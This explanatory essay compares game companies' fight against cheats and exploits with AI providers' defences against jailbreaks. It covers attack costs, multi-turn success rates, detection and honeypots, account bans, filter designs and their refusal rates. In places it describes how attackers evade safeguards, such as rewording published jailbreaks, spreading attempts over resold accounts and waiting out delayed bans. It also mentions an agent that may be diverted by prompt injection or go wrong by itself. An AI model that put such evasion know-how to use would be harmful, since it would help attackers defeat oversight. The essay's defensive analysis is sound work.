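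Grok's defences may have improved a lot. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, scores models on how well they resist common attacks. In July, its scores ranged from 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5 down to 16.25 for Grok 4.3. In its later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 came third with 93.31, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. If the scores are a fair guide, a developer can close most of the gap on well-known attacks within months. FAR.AI made the same point when it published its results, since every weakness it found was of a type that other companies already defend against.

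However, resistance to well-known attacks is a low standard. Cisco's *proprietary problems* compares single messages with longer conversations on 15 hosted models. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2% of single-message attacks succeeded, compared with 11% of attacks that continued over several messages. Against GPT-5.4, the rates were 3% and 25%. A few models did better in the longer conversations, but none resisted every attack. A price based on fixed attacks, like FAR.AI's, will therefore tend to overstate what a persistent attacker has to spend on requests.

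### Whom a high price stops

Cheaters have to keep paying because they want the cheat to work in every match. An update that breaks it for a week wastes about a quarter of a month's subscription, and a buyer who is detected may lose their account. Someone who wants one set of dangerous instructions from an AI model may need a jailbreak to work only once, and then loses nothing if the provider fixes the fault the next morning. FAR.AI's prices are for universal jailbreaks, and a jailbreak that gets a single answer probably costs less. Fixes are a bigger obstacle to someone who needs a model's help every day, such as a member of a criminal group that develops and updates malware. The evidence from games applies best to these attackers because they are the most like cheaters.

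An attacker can also use any AI model that is good enough for the job, whereas a cheat for *Battlefield 1* is useless to someone who wants to win at *Valorant*. In practice, the price of dangerous help is therefore the lowest price of breaking any capable model. As a result, the safeguards that cost $14,000 to break on two of the models in July 2026 were much less useful to the public than to the companies that built them. Some alternatives are weaker still. FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every field it tested. Safeguards that are expensive to break protect the public most when the model can do something dangerous that others can't.

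That advantage does not last, because the cost of building a model of a given ability keeps falling. AISI estimated in December 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. It argues that strong safeguards on the leading models are still worthwhile, because they give governments and companies time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available.

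An exploit can also be expensive to find but cheap to use. Cheat makers spread their development costs over many subscribers. Someone who spent $14,200 to find a jailbreak could recover the money by charging 1,000 customers $14.20 each, and Lavi Cheats has more customers than that even by the low estimate. But the seller would face the problem Gleave describes, because a provider is more likely to notice and repair a jailbreak that many people use. Cheat sellers respond to repairs by updating their products. A jailbreak seller who had to spend thousands of dollars on a new search after each repair would need a large and steady income.

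Some attackers can easily afford to develop an exploit. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, AISI's seven hours of expert work would cost $700, and three weeks of full-time work would cost $12,000. Those sums might stop a teenager or a lone extremist with little money, though finding a skilled person willing to do the work may be the greater obstacle. They would not stop a government laboratory. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that Anthropic caught state-backed research groups and several scientists using its model for potentially dangerous biological research.

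The price of a jailbreak also doesn't show what the attacker gets for it. A $50 jailbreak that produces rude jokes matters less than a $10,000 one that produces a working plan for a weapon. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, to grade jailbreaks much as security engineers grade software faults. The grade would depend on how much ability the jailbreak gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Developers need a common scale of this kind. Gleave says FAR.AI has reported similar universal jailbreaks to different companies, and that one treated the problem as its highest priority while another replied that fixing it was not on its roadmap.

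## Can exploiters be detected and shut out?

Someone who can afford an exploit may keep buying new ones, so game companies also try to identify and remove cheaters. They have to do this without banning honest players who are very good.

### Reports and replays

Most online games let players report suspected cheaters. These reports are useful but often wrong. Richman's *valorant devs are asking players to report cheaters more often* quotes the anti-cheat team for Valorant, a shooting game, as saying that only 60% of players with 20 reports get a ban after review.

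Valve, the maker of *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, had experienced players watch recordings of reported players and vote on whether each one had cheated. In 2016, when the game's community was talking about almost nothing but cheating, Valve programmer John McDonald began building VACnet, a program to find suspects automatically. PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters* describes how VACnet worked, based on a talk McDonald gave in 2018.

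VACnet looked for aimbots, which have to act when the player shoots. For each shot, it recorded the weapon, the distance, whether the shot hit, and how the player's aim moved from half a second before the shot to a quarter of a second after. One good shot is weak evidence of cheating, so it took 140 shots from eight rounds of play and estimated how likely a jury was to convict. It sent the case to the jury if the chance was high.

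Juries convicted in 15% to 30% of the cases that players reported and in 80% to 95% of those that VACnet submitted. When Valve quietly introduced the program to a mode for teams of two, the conviction rate stayed at 99% until cheaters adapted. Game Developer's *Using deep learning to combat cheating in Counter-Strike* (2020) also reports Valve's claim that retraining the program could enable it to detect new cheats within hours and had made some types a hundred times rarer.

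The conviction rates come from Valve, and they do not show what share of cheaters VACnet caught. Suppose 1,000 people are cheating and VACnet submits only the 100 most obvious cases. If juries convict 95, the conviction rate is 95%, but 905 cheaters are still playing. McDonald said that subtle cheats remained difficult. VACnet also learned from the juries' verdicts, so it would tend to miss any kind of cheating that jurors did not recognise. Upcomer's *CS:GO hackers cheat Overwatch system to circumvent bans* reports that some cheaters also manipulated the jury system, which Valve called Overwatch, to avoid bans.

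VACnet's main advantage was that it ran entirely on Valve's computers. *Robocalypse Now*, GDC Vault's summary of McDonald's talk, notes that VACnet needed no software on the player's machine, so cheat makers had nothing to take apart. But it needed a lot of hardware. People played about 600,000 matches a day, and each took four minutes of computing, or 2.4 million minutes in total. A processor has 1,440 minutes in a day, so Valve needed about 1,700 processors and bought twice that number to leave room for growth.

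### Why accurate detectors accuse innocent people

Researchers often report very accurate detectors. Alangari and Alharbi cite one that recognised aimbots in *Counter-Strike* with 98.9% accuracy from mouse and keyboard data. But a detector this good can still be wrong about most of the people it flags, because cheaters are rare.

Suppose that 1% of 100,000 players cheat. A detector catches 99% of cheaters and wrongly flags 1% of honest players. It flags 990 of the 1,000 cheaters and 990 of the 99,000 honest players, so half of the people it flags are innocent. In general, if *c* is the share of players who cheat, *d* the share of cheaters the detector catches and *f* the share of honest players it wrongly flags, then

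innocent share of those flagged = (1 − c)f / (cd + (1 − c)f)

The same detector does better where cheating is common and much worse where it is rare.

| Share of players who cheat | Cheaters flagged per 100,000 players | Honest players flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,900 | 900 | 8% |
| 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 999 | 91% |
| 0.054% | 53 | 999 | 95% |

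The last row is an estimate for a real game, the shooter *Battlefield 6*. *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that EA, the game's publisher, counted at least one confirmed or suspected cheater in 3.41% of matches at the end of September 2026. If every match had 64 players and cheaters were spread at random, about one player in 1,850, or 0.054%, would be cheating.

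One remedy is to collect more evidence on each player. Alangari and Alharbi describe a detector for *Mario Kart Wii* that performed fairly poorly on single frames but much better on whole races. Its score, which combines the share of cheaters caught with the share of accusations that were correct, rose from 0.77 to 0.91 out of 1. VACnet uses 140 shots for the same reason.

A company can also require two different tests to agree. If each test wrongly flags 1% of honest players, and the errors are unrelated, both will flag only one honest player in 10,000. In the example with 1,000 cheaters, both tests would flag about 980 cheaters and ten honest players.

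In practice, errors are often related, because the same unusual play can set off both tests. EA reported in a 28 August post on *Battlefield 6* (2026) that its estimate of cheating had been rising for months without a matching change in known cheats. The increase came from reports against highly skilled players, especially helicopter pilots and vehicle crews who could legitimately kill more than 100 opponents in a match. A test that looked for improbable scores would have flagged the same pilots. EA also found one account that had reported almost everyone in every match it played. The company uses reports to decide whom to investigate, but never bans anyone on reports alone, however many there are.

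### A trap that only a cheat touches

Companies can avoid most of this problem by finding something that only cheaters do. Valve did this in its strategy game *Dota 2* in February 2023. It had learned that a popular cheat read information inside the game client that players were not supposed to see. PC Gamer's *Valve lured 40,000 Dota cheaters into a trap* explains that Valve released an update containing a section of data that the game would never read in normal play, then banned over 40,000 accounts whose software had read it. Valve said it had "extremely high confidence" in every ban.

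That confidence seems justified, because this kind of trap does not depend on how well anyone plays. If it wrongly flagged one honest player in a million, a game with 100,000 players and 1,000 cheaters would probably have no false accusations. But Valve had to understand the cheat before it could build the trap, and the trap could catch only people whose cheats read that section. Nobody outside Valve can tell what share of cheaters the 40,000 represent.

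Valve also gave up the trap by announcing it. Kerr (2023) reports in *Valve uses "honeypot" to catch and permanently ban 40,000 cheaters in Dota* that Valve had by then fixed the fault the cheat relied on. It therefore had little reason to keep the method secret.

### Bans that arrive late

If a company bans a cheater at once, the cheat's maker can work out how the company detected it. The maker changes one feature, tries again and sees whether the company bans the account. Some companies therefore keep a list of cheaters for weeks and ban them all on the same day.

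*We Will Always Be One Step Ahead of Them* (De Paoli and Kerr, 2010) describes what happened when the German company CipSoft tried to detect and shut out cheaters in *Tibia*, an online fantasy game with an estimated 300,000 players. Many players used bots, programs that fight monsters and collect treasure while the player is away. De Paoli and Kerr collected hundreds of discussion threads from the game's official forums and the forums of two companies that sold bots. They also played the game themselves for at least six hours a week.

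Before 2009, players could use bots with little risk. At the end of January 2009, CipSoft carried out its first mass ban using a new detection tool. It then ran similar bans about once a month, each covering some 5,000 accounts, and refused to discuss how the tool worked.

On the day of the first ban, the owner of BlackD, one of the bot sellers, published two theories: that the game searched players' computers for the names of installed bots, and that CipSoft searched chat logs for players who had mentioned bots by name. Customers soon refuted the chat-log theory. One had mentioned bots thousands of times without being banned, and another had lost an account without ever mentioning them.

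BlackD released a new version that hid the bot's name and varied its actions to look more human. In early February, it asked customers to create new characters, use only the new version with them, and wait for the next mass ban. The characters had to be new because CipSoft might already have marked the old ones. The ban came on 3 March and included some of the new characters. After a third ban, on 2 April, BlackD advised customers not to use bots with their main characters. They could still run bots on secondary characters and transfer the gold.

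The delay meant BlackD got one result a month. It could partly make up for this by having many customers test different versions at once, but an account might survive by luck or because CipSoft was saving it for a later ban. By the time De Paoli and Kerr wrote their study, neither bot company had produced a bot that reliably escaped detection.

Bans were also a serious penalty because a *Tibia* character takes a long time to build. A year's licence for BlackD's bot cost €10, so the character was usually the greater loss. In a poll on BlackD's forum after the first ban, 34 of 107 people said they had stopped using bots because of it. The poll was not representative, and De Paoli and Kerr could not measure how much botting took place in the game. Their evidence shows that the bans disrupted the sellers' business, but some botting evidently moved to characters that players were willing to lose.

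While a company delays banning cheaters, they keep spoiling other people's games. EA has chosen to act quickly in *Battlefield 6*, and says it bans most cheaters within their first few matches or hours of play.

### A year of company counts

EA publishes a monthly "match infection rate", the share of *Battlefield 6* matches with at least one confirmed or suspected cheater. These are the company's own counts, and its post on the January figures, EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026), gives two reasons to read them with care. Better detection can raise the rate, as it did in January when EA learned to recognise six more "stealth" cheats, which keep their users' play unremarkable to avoid reports. EA also revises old figures as evidence comes in, and a month after putting the rate for 31 December at 3.09%, it lowered the figure to 2.28%.

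| Period | Start | Turning points | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week, October 2025 | – | Average of about 2% | – |
| January 2026 | 2.38% | – | 3.60% |
| February | 3.72% | 5.01% on the 15th, 2.30% on the 25th | Rising |
| May | 4.81% | 5.61% on the 11th, 3.14% on the 19th | 5.09% |
| June | 5.52% | 6.37% on the 11th, 5.88% on the 24th | 6.59% |
| August | 4.64% | 2.89% on the 25th | 3.24% |
| September | 3.51% | 3.64% on the 2nd, 3.27% on the 10th | 3.41% |

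The first-week figure comes from EA's launch post, and the August figures come from *Battlefield 6's August Match Infection Rate Fell to 2.89%* (Kicevski, 2026). EA published the figures in the last two rows after changing its definition to exclude the skilled players whom others kept reporting, so those rows are not comparable with the ones above.

The clearest pattern is that the rate falls sharply and then rises again. EA (2026) reports that new detection methods cut the rate by more than half in ten days in February, and that it then began to rise as cheat makers responded. EA later tried a version of CipSoft's tactic, holding back several new detection methods and switching them all on when a competitive mode opened on 12 May. The rate fell from 5.61% to 3.14% in about a week, but by the end of the month it had risen again by about four-fifths of that drop.

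Cheat makers recovered by exploiting an exception. The game requires a security chip called a TPM, which helps the anti-cheat software check that nobody has tampered with the computer's startup process. Some honest players had faulty chips, so EA had let in computers without a working one, and cheat makers learned to fake compliance. EA believes that most of the 1.24% of accounts without a genuine working chip belonged to cheaters. It still gave players several weeks of warnings before closing the gap on 28 August, and it acknowledges that the delay let the rate climb in June. The August low came three days before the stricter rule took effect, so the rule cannot explain it.

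EA's other counts are less informative. In September, 107 of the 111 cheat sellers, products and communities it tracked had reported a problem, such as a detection notice or a broken feature. In June, when the infection rate was the highest in the table, 107 of 112 had reported one. A seller with one broken feature counts the same as one that has shut down. EA also blocked twice as many cheating attempts in September as in May, which could mean better blocking or more cheating.

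The same doubt applies to the number of bans. Kicevski (2026), in *Apex Legends' Javelin Anti-Cheat Bans 51% More Cheaters and Speeds Up Enforcement*, reports that the new anti-cheat in another EA game bans 51% more cheaters than the old one. Without an estimate of how many cheaters there are, nobody can tell how much of the increase comes from better detection.

### Does cheating spread?

Removing a cheater may also prevent other people from starting. In *Cheating in Online Gaming Spreads Through Observation and Victimization*, Kim and Tsvetkova (2021) studied more than a million matches of *PUBG*, a shooting game in which up to 100 players fight until one player or team remains. They looked for players who began cheating after watching cheaters kill others or being killed by one themselves. Some of these sequences would occur by chance, so they compared the real matches with shuffled versions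 that kept the same teams and pattern of killings.

Only players who had both watched cheating and suffered from it, each more than once, took up cheating more often than chance would predict. A single encounter had no clear effect. This suggests that a company gains most by removing cheaters before the same players meet them repeatedly, although the study could not rule out other differences between the players who started cheating and those who did not.

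People who jailbreak AI models rarely harm another user in a way that invites revenge. Jailbreaks spread mainly through published methods that others can copy, and closing the author's account does not remove a method from the internet.

### Detecting misuse of hosted models

A provider of a hosted model sees more of its users' behaviour than a game company does, because a jailbreak has to pass through the provider's machines, while a wallhack runs on the player's computer. The provider can also search old messages for a newly discovered attack and run its detectors where attackers cannot inspect them.

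Rarity is a much bigger problem for AI providers than for games. Suppose a service has 700 million weekly users, of whom one in 100,000 wants help with a serious crime. A detector that, as above, catches 99% of offenders and wrongly flags 1% of innocent users would flag 6,930 of these 7,000 people, along with about 7 million others. If staff took five minutes to review each case, the provider would need about 14,600 full-time reviewers. A detector that wrongly flagged only one innocent user in 100,000 would leave about 14,000 cases, which 30 reviewers could handle.

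Reviewers of AI conversations also have a harder task than Valve's jurors, who had to decide only whether a program was aiming the gun. The rules forbid that whatever the player's reasons. A student of toxicology and a poisoner may ask a chatbot the same question, and a reviewer cannot tell from the question which of them wrote it. Longer records help, since a person's later questions may reveal a purpose, but a provider cannot wait for the equivalent of 140 shots if the first answer would already be dangerous.

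For the same reason, providers cannot delay a refusal the way CipSoft delayed its bans. A game company can let a cheater play for another month, though this spoils some matches. To hide that it has noticed an attack, an AI provider would have to give the attacker the answer. It therefore refuses, and the attacker learns within seconds that the attempt failed. Someone who sent one message a minute could make 43,200 attempts in the 30 days that BlackD's customers waited for a single result.

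Providers can delay banning an account they have flagged. They can refuse a request without revealing the flag, watch which other accounts try the same thing, and close them all at once. This hides how they link accounts, but attackers can still see which messages work. The delay also gives attackers more attempts, so it makes sense only if the safeguards are likely to hold until the ban.

Traps can also catch attacks on AI models in a few situations. Honest users have little reason to send the exact text of a published jailbreak, so a provider can treat that text much as Valve treated a read of the hidden data. Curious people and researchers will set off this alarm too, and an attacker can avoid it by rewording. A company that uses an AI agent can set a better trap by placing a fake password that no task requires among its files. If the agent tries to use the password, someone has probably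 diverted it with a prompt injection, or the agent has gone badly wrong by itself.

### Accounts and identities

Closing an account is a weaker penalty when the account is easy to replace. A banned *Tibia* player could lose a character that had taken months to build, but most banned chatbot users lose only their saved conversations and perhaps the rest of a month's subscription.

The cost of bans to an attacker is easy to estimate. Suppose finding a jailbreak takes 2,000 attempts, the provider closes an account after 100 suspicious ones, and a new account costs $20. The attacker needs 20 accounts, which cost $400. If each new customer had to leave a $500 deposit and lost it if banned, the same search would cost $10,000 in deposits. Gleave proposes a minimum deposit for this reason. The deposit fails if the attacker can buy access from a reseller who spreads the attempts over other people's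 accounts.

Anthropic's 2026 reports suggest that bans can come too late or fail to last. The criminals who used Claude to steal login tokens needed less than two days. In the campaigns to copy Claude, new accounts soon replaced those Anthropic closed. The reports cover only the cases Anthropic noticed, so, like VACnet's conviction rate, they cannot show how many went undetected.

Just as game companies tie bans to hardware or phone numbers, AI providers can tie them to a person's legal identity. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a check for organisations that wanted to use some of its most advanced models through its programming interface. Someone from the organisation had to show a government-issued ID, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

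An identity check can also help when hostile and legitimate questions look alike. A provider that cannot tell from the wording whether a question about a virus is hostile may be able to confirm that the person asking works at a vaccine laboratory. It could then answer such questions only for verified researchers, who should be less likely to misuse the answers.

Identity checks are less useful against dangerous users who have genuine credentials. The state-backed research groups and scientists whom Anthropic caught doing potentially dangerous biological work might well have passed one. Anthropic would then have known who they were, which would have made a ban harder to evade and an investigation easier, but it still would not have known what they intended.

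None of these measures works on open-weight models, because people who run their own copies need no account. An attacker banned from every hosted service can therefore still use the best open model, and loses only the extra ability of the best hosted one.

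## Do fixes last, and what do they cost honest users?

Banning one attacker leaves the fault for others to exploit, so the company also has to repair it. In an ordinary program, a programmer can usually find the lines responsible. The reactor exploit in *EVE Online*, for example, came from a skipped check, and restoring that check closes the exploit for every player's reactors.

After fixing an exploit, a game company can replay it on the repaired version to confirm that it no longer works. If the fault was on the server, every player gets the fix when the server restarts. Patches against third-party cheats don't last as long, because sellers often have a new version ready within days.

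### Old versions that keep their glitches

Players who don't want a patch can keep using an unpatched copy of the game. Nintendo sold several versions of *Ocarina of Time* on cartridge, and speedrunners choose the one with the glitches they need. They do the same with newer games that update over the internet. When the shooting game *Borderlands 2* had reached version 1.8, keen runners were still playing version 1.1, according to Ljung's *Speedrunning design*.

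Speedrunners who use glitches are honest users who lose something when a developer fixes one. Ljung advises makers of single-player games to leave a glitch alone if ordinary players are unlikely to encounter it, because removing it would drive speedrunners away for little benefit. For games where players compete online, Ljung thinks it is safer to fix every glitch, however minor.

### A fix that created another exploit

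In autumn 2021, players of Amazon's online fantasy game *New World* kept finding new ways to duplicate gold. Rock Paper Shotgun's *New World turns wealth and character transfers back on* reports that Amazon first disabled character transfers between servers because of a duplication bug. On 1 November, Amazon disabled all transfers of wealth between players, according to MeinMMO's *New World disables coin transfer because players escalate with gold dupes*.

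This also stopped honest players from buying from one another on the market, so those who wanted to craft had to gather all the materials themselves. SlashGear's *Amazon's New World Just Had A Dire 24 Hours* questions why Amazon did not take the game offline while it looked for the fault.

The suspension created a new exploit within hours. Groups of players can govern towns and pay for improvements from a shared treasury. While transfers were off, the game failed to carry out the improvement and added its price to the treasury instead of deducting it. Players who clicked again because nothing seemed to have happened received more gold each time. PC Gamer's *Players are accidentally triggering New World's latest gold duplication exploit* quotes a player who had done this about ten times and was worried about the consequences. Amazon had just threatened to punish anyone who used the original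 exploit.

In New World's patch notes (2021), Amazon acknowledged introducing this fault "by disabling trading". It released a fix on 4 November and said the fault would not return if it had to disable trading again. It also took back the extra gold, including from players who triggered the fault by accident. DBLTAP's *Amazon to Take 'Remediation Steps' Against New World Coin Dupers* (2021) reports that Amazon promised to help companies that had fallen behind on taxes or town maintenance because of the suspension.

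Amazon had to disable trading again less than two weeks later. Inven Global reported that players had found a way to copy furniture, including valuable trophies. Amazon restored transfers on 16 November. In a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *New World permabans over 1200 accounts for duping exploits*, it said that players had found the earlier fault by manipulating the messages their computers sent to the server, and called the furniture exploit "a similar attack against a different game system". So even when programmers can identify and rewrite the faulty code, a similar exploit may still work elsewhere.

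Amazon permanently banned more than 1,200 players. By its own count, the first bans removed over 80% of the value that players had duplicated, and later bans removed 98% of the rest. That left less than 0.4%, which Amazon said belonged to people who had stumbled on a fault without exploiting it. The bans may have been less precise than this suggests, because Kicevski (2021), in *Amazon Games shuts down New World's economy*, mentions friends who lost their accounts after buying duplicated items.

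### RuneScape's trade limits

*RuneScape*, another online fantasy game, had a much broader restriction for three years. Its developer, Jagex, wanted to stop people from selling the game's gold for real money. Sellers used bots to collect the gold and often paid for their accounts with stolen credit cards. They could replace banned accounts, but they always had to hand the gold to the buyer for little or nothing in return in the game.

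In December 2007, Jagex announced that it would end such unbalanced trades. Under the limit described in RuneScape's *Trade and Drop Changes*, no player could gain or lose more than 3,000 coins of value through trade in any 15 minutes. A player could still swap an item worth 15,000 coins for one worth 17,000, but could not give a friend a valuable present. Jagex applied the limit at once to certain accounts, mostly new ones, because most sellers were using new accounts. It gave everyone else until January to prepare.

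Sellers would look for other ways to deliver gold, so Jagex tried to close those as well. It had already changed the game's shops, duels and parties. Now it hid valuable dropped items from other players. It also stopped players from taking a dead character's belongings, except in one area. This changed the Wilderness, a region where players had fought one another for their possessions.

Jagex's fix was thorough because it blocked what every form of delivery had in common, instead of one method at a time. But this also blocked honest gifts and winnings, which worked the same way. The company tried to provide substitutes, such as a way to share rewards after fighting together. It still warned, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Runescape cracking down hard on RMT* (2007), that the change would be "tough for law-abiding players" and would not bring in money or members.

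Jagex soon loosened the limit for players who were unlikely to be sellers. When the rule took effect for everyone, paying members who had completed enough quests could make trades in which the two sides differed in value by up to 30,000 coins, according to RuneScape's *Unbalanced Trade Removal*. Jagex later raised the maximum again. The looser limits probably helped honest players much more than sellers, because a seller who expects to lose an account soon has little reason to spend weeks completing quests on it.

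About a year after the change, Andrew Gower, one of the game's creators, called it a "huge undeniable success" in RuneScape's *Wilderness and Real-World Trading Q&A*. Gower said that bots, gold selling and credit card fraud were at some of the lowest levels the company had seen, but gave no figures. Gower believed the game would no longer exist without the change. Gower's main regret was not introducing new ways for players to fight one another before removing the old one.

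Many players never accepted the loss of free trade and the old Wilderness. Gerhard announced in *Wilderness and Free Trade Referendum* that a petition to restore them had collected 1.2 million votes in less than a day. Jagex then held a formal vote, which opened on 24 December 2010. Voters had to log in and could answer yes, no or "I don't mind either way". RuneScape Wiki gives the final count as 1,234,658 votes, and Gerhard put the share in favour at 91% in *RuneScape Referendum*. Both features returned on 1 February 2011.

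The result shows strong feeling among those who voted, but the question combined free trade with the Wilderness, so nobody can tell how many wanted only one of them. Jagex had also invited former players to vote. They may have left because of the restrictions, and would not necessarily have to play alongside the bots.

Caoili (2011) reported that Jagex said it could restore free trade because its systems could now detect cheating quickly. That was too optimistic. Later that year, the company called more botting the "inevitable" result of its decision and admitted in RuneScape's *Update on our ongoing battle against bots* that "the war is not going in our favour". Other things had changed since 2007, including the bots, but the rise in botting is fair evidence that the trade limit had been preventing much of it.

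The company next tried a narrower rule. Gerhard announced in *Anti-Gold-Farming Measures* that new accounts that paid nothing could give away at most 25,000 coins in 24 hours. The original limit of 3,000 coins every 15 minutes had allowed up to 288,000 a day, so the new limit was more than ten times as strict. But it applied only to the accounts that sellers could create and discard most cheaply. Existing players were exempt, and anyone could remove the limit permanently by paying for membership.

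Jagex also gave buyers a legal alternative. Players could buy a Bond from the company for £3 and trade it to another player for in-game goods. MCV's *Jagex chokes RuneScape gold farmers with Bonds system* reports that this crackdown reduced the wealth generated by gold farming by over 80%. If so, Jagex greatly reduced the exploit by lowering demand for it, without placing another limit on everyone's trade.

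### Repairing a model

The provider of a hosted model can also deliver a repair to every user at once. It has no faulty line to rewrite, but it does have several other options:

- It can change the instructions that its system places before each conversation. This is quick, but the model may not follow them reliably.
- It can add a filter or retrain an existing one. With the filters that Sharma and colleagues built, Anthropic can revise the written list of subjects and generate new training examples when the threat changes.
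- It can train the model further, often on attacks that worked. This takes longer and may change how the model answers unrelated requests.
- It can withdraw a feature or an entire model, either from everyone or from certain customers.

The restored check in *EVE Online* would apply to every reactor, including ones that nobody had tested. Training a model to refuse an attack doesn't guarantee that it will refuse every variation. Suppose a shop finds 1,000 messages that make its chatbot reveal its private instructions and trains the chatbot to refuse them. The chatbot will probably refuse similar messages too, but nobody can list in advance which ones are similar enough, so a customer who asks in a different way may still get the instructions. Filters have the same weakness because they also learn from examples.

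Even confirming that a known attack no longer works takes more effort than replaying a glitch. If an attack used to succeed 10% of the time and now fails 100 times in a row, then by the rule of three it could still succeed up to 3% of the time. More attempts can reduce that uncertainty, but they reveal little about variants the provider has not thought of.

Developers do not always block attacks that are already public. In May 2026, FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that a known jailbreak of an earlier DeepSeek model still worked on its successor.

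When a developer improves the next version of an open-weight model, the old weights remain on other people's computers. An attacker can keep using them, just as a speedrunner can keep playing version 1.1 of *Borderlands 2*. The old model becomes less attractive as better ones appear, while an old game keeps the glitches that speedrunners want. But any dangerous help the old model can give remains available as long as someone keeps a copy. A provider of hosted models can retire an old version completely, at some inconvenience to customers who have built products around it.

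### What better filters cost

Anthropic made a broader repair to its filters. The older system had one filter for the user's message and another for the model's reply, and attackers exploited that separation. The company replaced them with a single filter that reads the reply in the context of the message. This roughly halved the rate at which red teamers found serious vulnerabilities, but increased the computation needed for filtering by half. Two further redesigns greatly reduced that computation.

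Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs. The final version starts with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while writing its answer. The probe checks every conversation with almost no extra compute and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate filter that needs more compute. The system then combines both scores to decide whether to stop the answer.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the older filters | Serious vulnerabilities per million red-team queries | Share of real queries refused |
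|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of filters | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Single filter that reads message and reply together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter followed by an expensive one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by an expensive filter | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The percentages for computing compare one set of filters with another and exclude the computing used to run the model. The filters Anthropic described in 2025 added 23% to the computing used to run the model. If the older pair in the table added about as much, the final version adds roughly 0.8%.

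The evidence that the final version is also harder to break is weaker, because it rests on one serious vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts. If the final version had the same rate of vulnerabilities as the older system, red teamers would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues caution that no defence is perfectly robust.

To measure refusals, Anthropic ran the final version alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic in December 2025. The final version flagged one query in 2,000, compared with about one in 260 for the system Anthropic had described earlier that year. The new design explains only part of this drop, since the older pair of filters in the table already refused far fewer than one in 260. Anthropic accepted somewhat more refusals than with the two previous designs in return for using much less computation.

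Some of the flagged queries were presumably real attacks, so honest users' queries made up less than the full 0.05%. But this figure covers only filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not the model's own refusals or filters for other subjects.

An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused. If 1% of queries concerned biology or chemistry and all the refusals fell on them, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the system refused 5% of those queries. That could seriously interrupt a chemist's work while most customers noticed nothing. This example is extreme, but it is plausible that refusals fall disproportionately on scientific queries. In Anthropic's tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did.

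A provider could do as Jagex did and apply its strictest limits to new accounts, relaxing them for customers with an established record or a verified profession. It would have to make the record hard to fake or buy. Jagex could rely on the tedium of completing quests, but someone can build up months of harmless use on an AI account with very little work.

### Measuring both kinds of mistake

Outsiders have begun to compare how companies balance safety with usefulness. On 1 December 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced its Safety Index in *Toward a safer future*. The index measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. If it counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would rank first.

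The index combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which checks whether refusals hold up against common attack techniques. The firm tests closed models through their developers' services. It runs open-weight models on its own computers without outside filters, because a determined attacker could do the same.

The final score gives more weight to refusing harmful requests, so it doesn't show on its own how a model treats honest users. Suppose the score were a weighted average in which refusing harmful requests counted twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would score 89.3, as would one that refused 90% and answered 88%. But the first would turn away honest users two and a half times as often, so customers should look at the two rates separately.

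The harmless requests in the index resemble harmful ones, so its refusal rates will normally be much higher than those in everyday use and can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.05%. The index begins with harms that almost everyone condemns and have no legitimate use. It leaves out subjects where the right answer depends heavily on judgement or context, which are often the subjects where a cautious model hurts honest users most.

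### Waiting until the filters are better

A company can also keep a model back until its safeguards improve. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of its most advanced new models. The pause will last until Anthropic has better systems for flagging harmful use, according to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026).

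*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the announcement as part of a wider argument for slowing AI development. Amodei still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because of what AI could do for medicine and science. But Amodei argues that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer builds and how the developer tests them.

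Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not affect the models Anthropic already offers.

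Pausing a release has an advantage over patching afterwards, because the provider cannot take back dangerous answers that users have already received. It also avoids the sudden disruption that *New World*'s players suffered, since nobody yet depends on an unreleased model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors did not seem to mind.

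Waiting for filters before releasing a new model hurts people who would have used it for worthwhile work, such as medical research or finding software faults before criminals do. These people are harder to count than refused queries or lost trades, and they lose more with every month the filters take.

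## Who looks for exploits, and do they report them?

A company can fix an exploit only if it knows about it. Sometimes it notices an attack in its own logs. Otherwise it depends on the people who find exploits to report them, and many of those people would lose something by doing so.

### Sharing among players

Speedrunners gain recognition by showing how a run works. Leaderboards generally require a video, so anyone who sets a record with a new glitch also shows it to every rival. Dupers can make money only until the company finds the fault, and the groups that ran *EVE Online*'s faulty reactors kept their method secret for about a year. Cheat sellers have to advertise what a cheat does but hide how it works.

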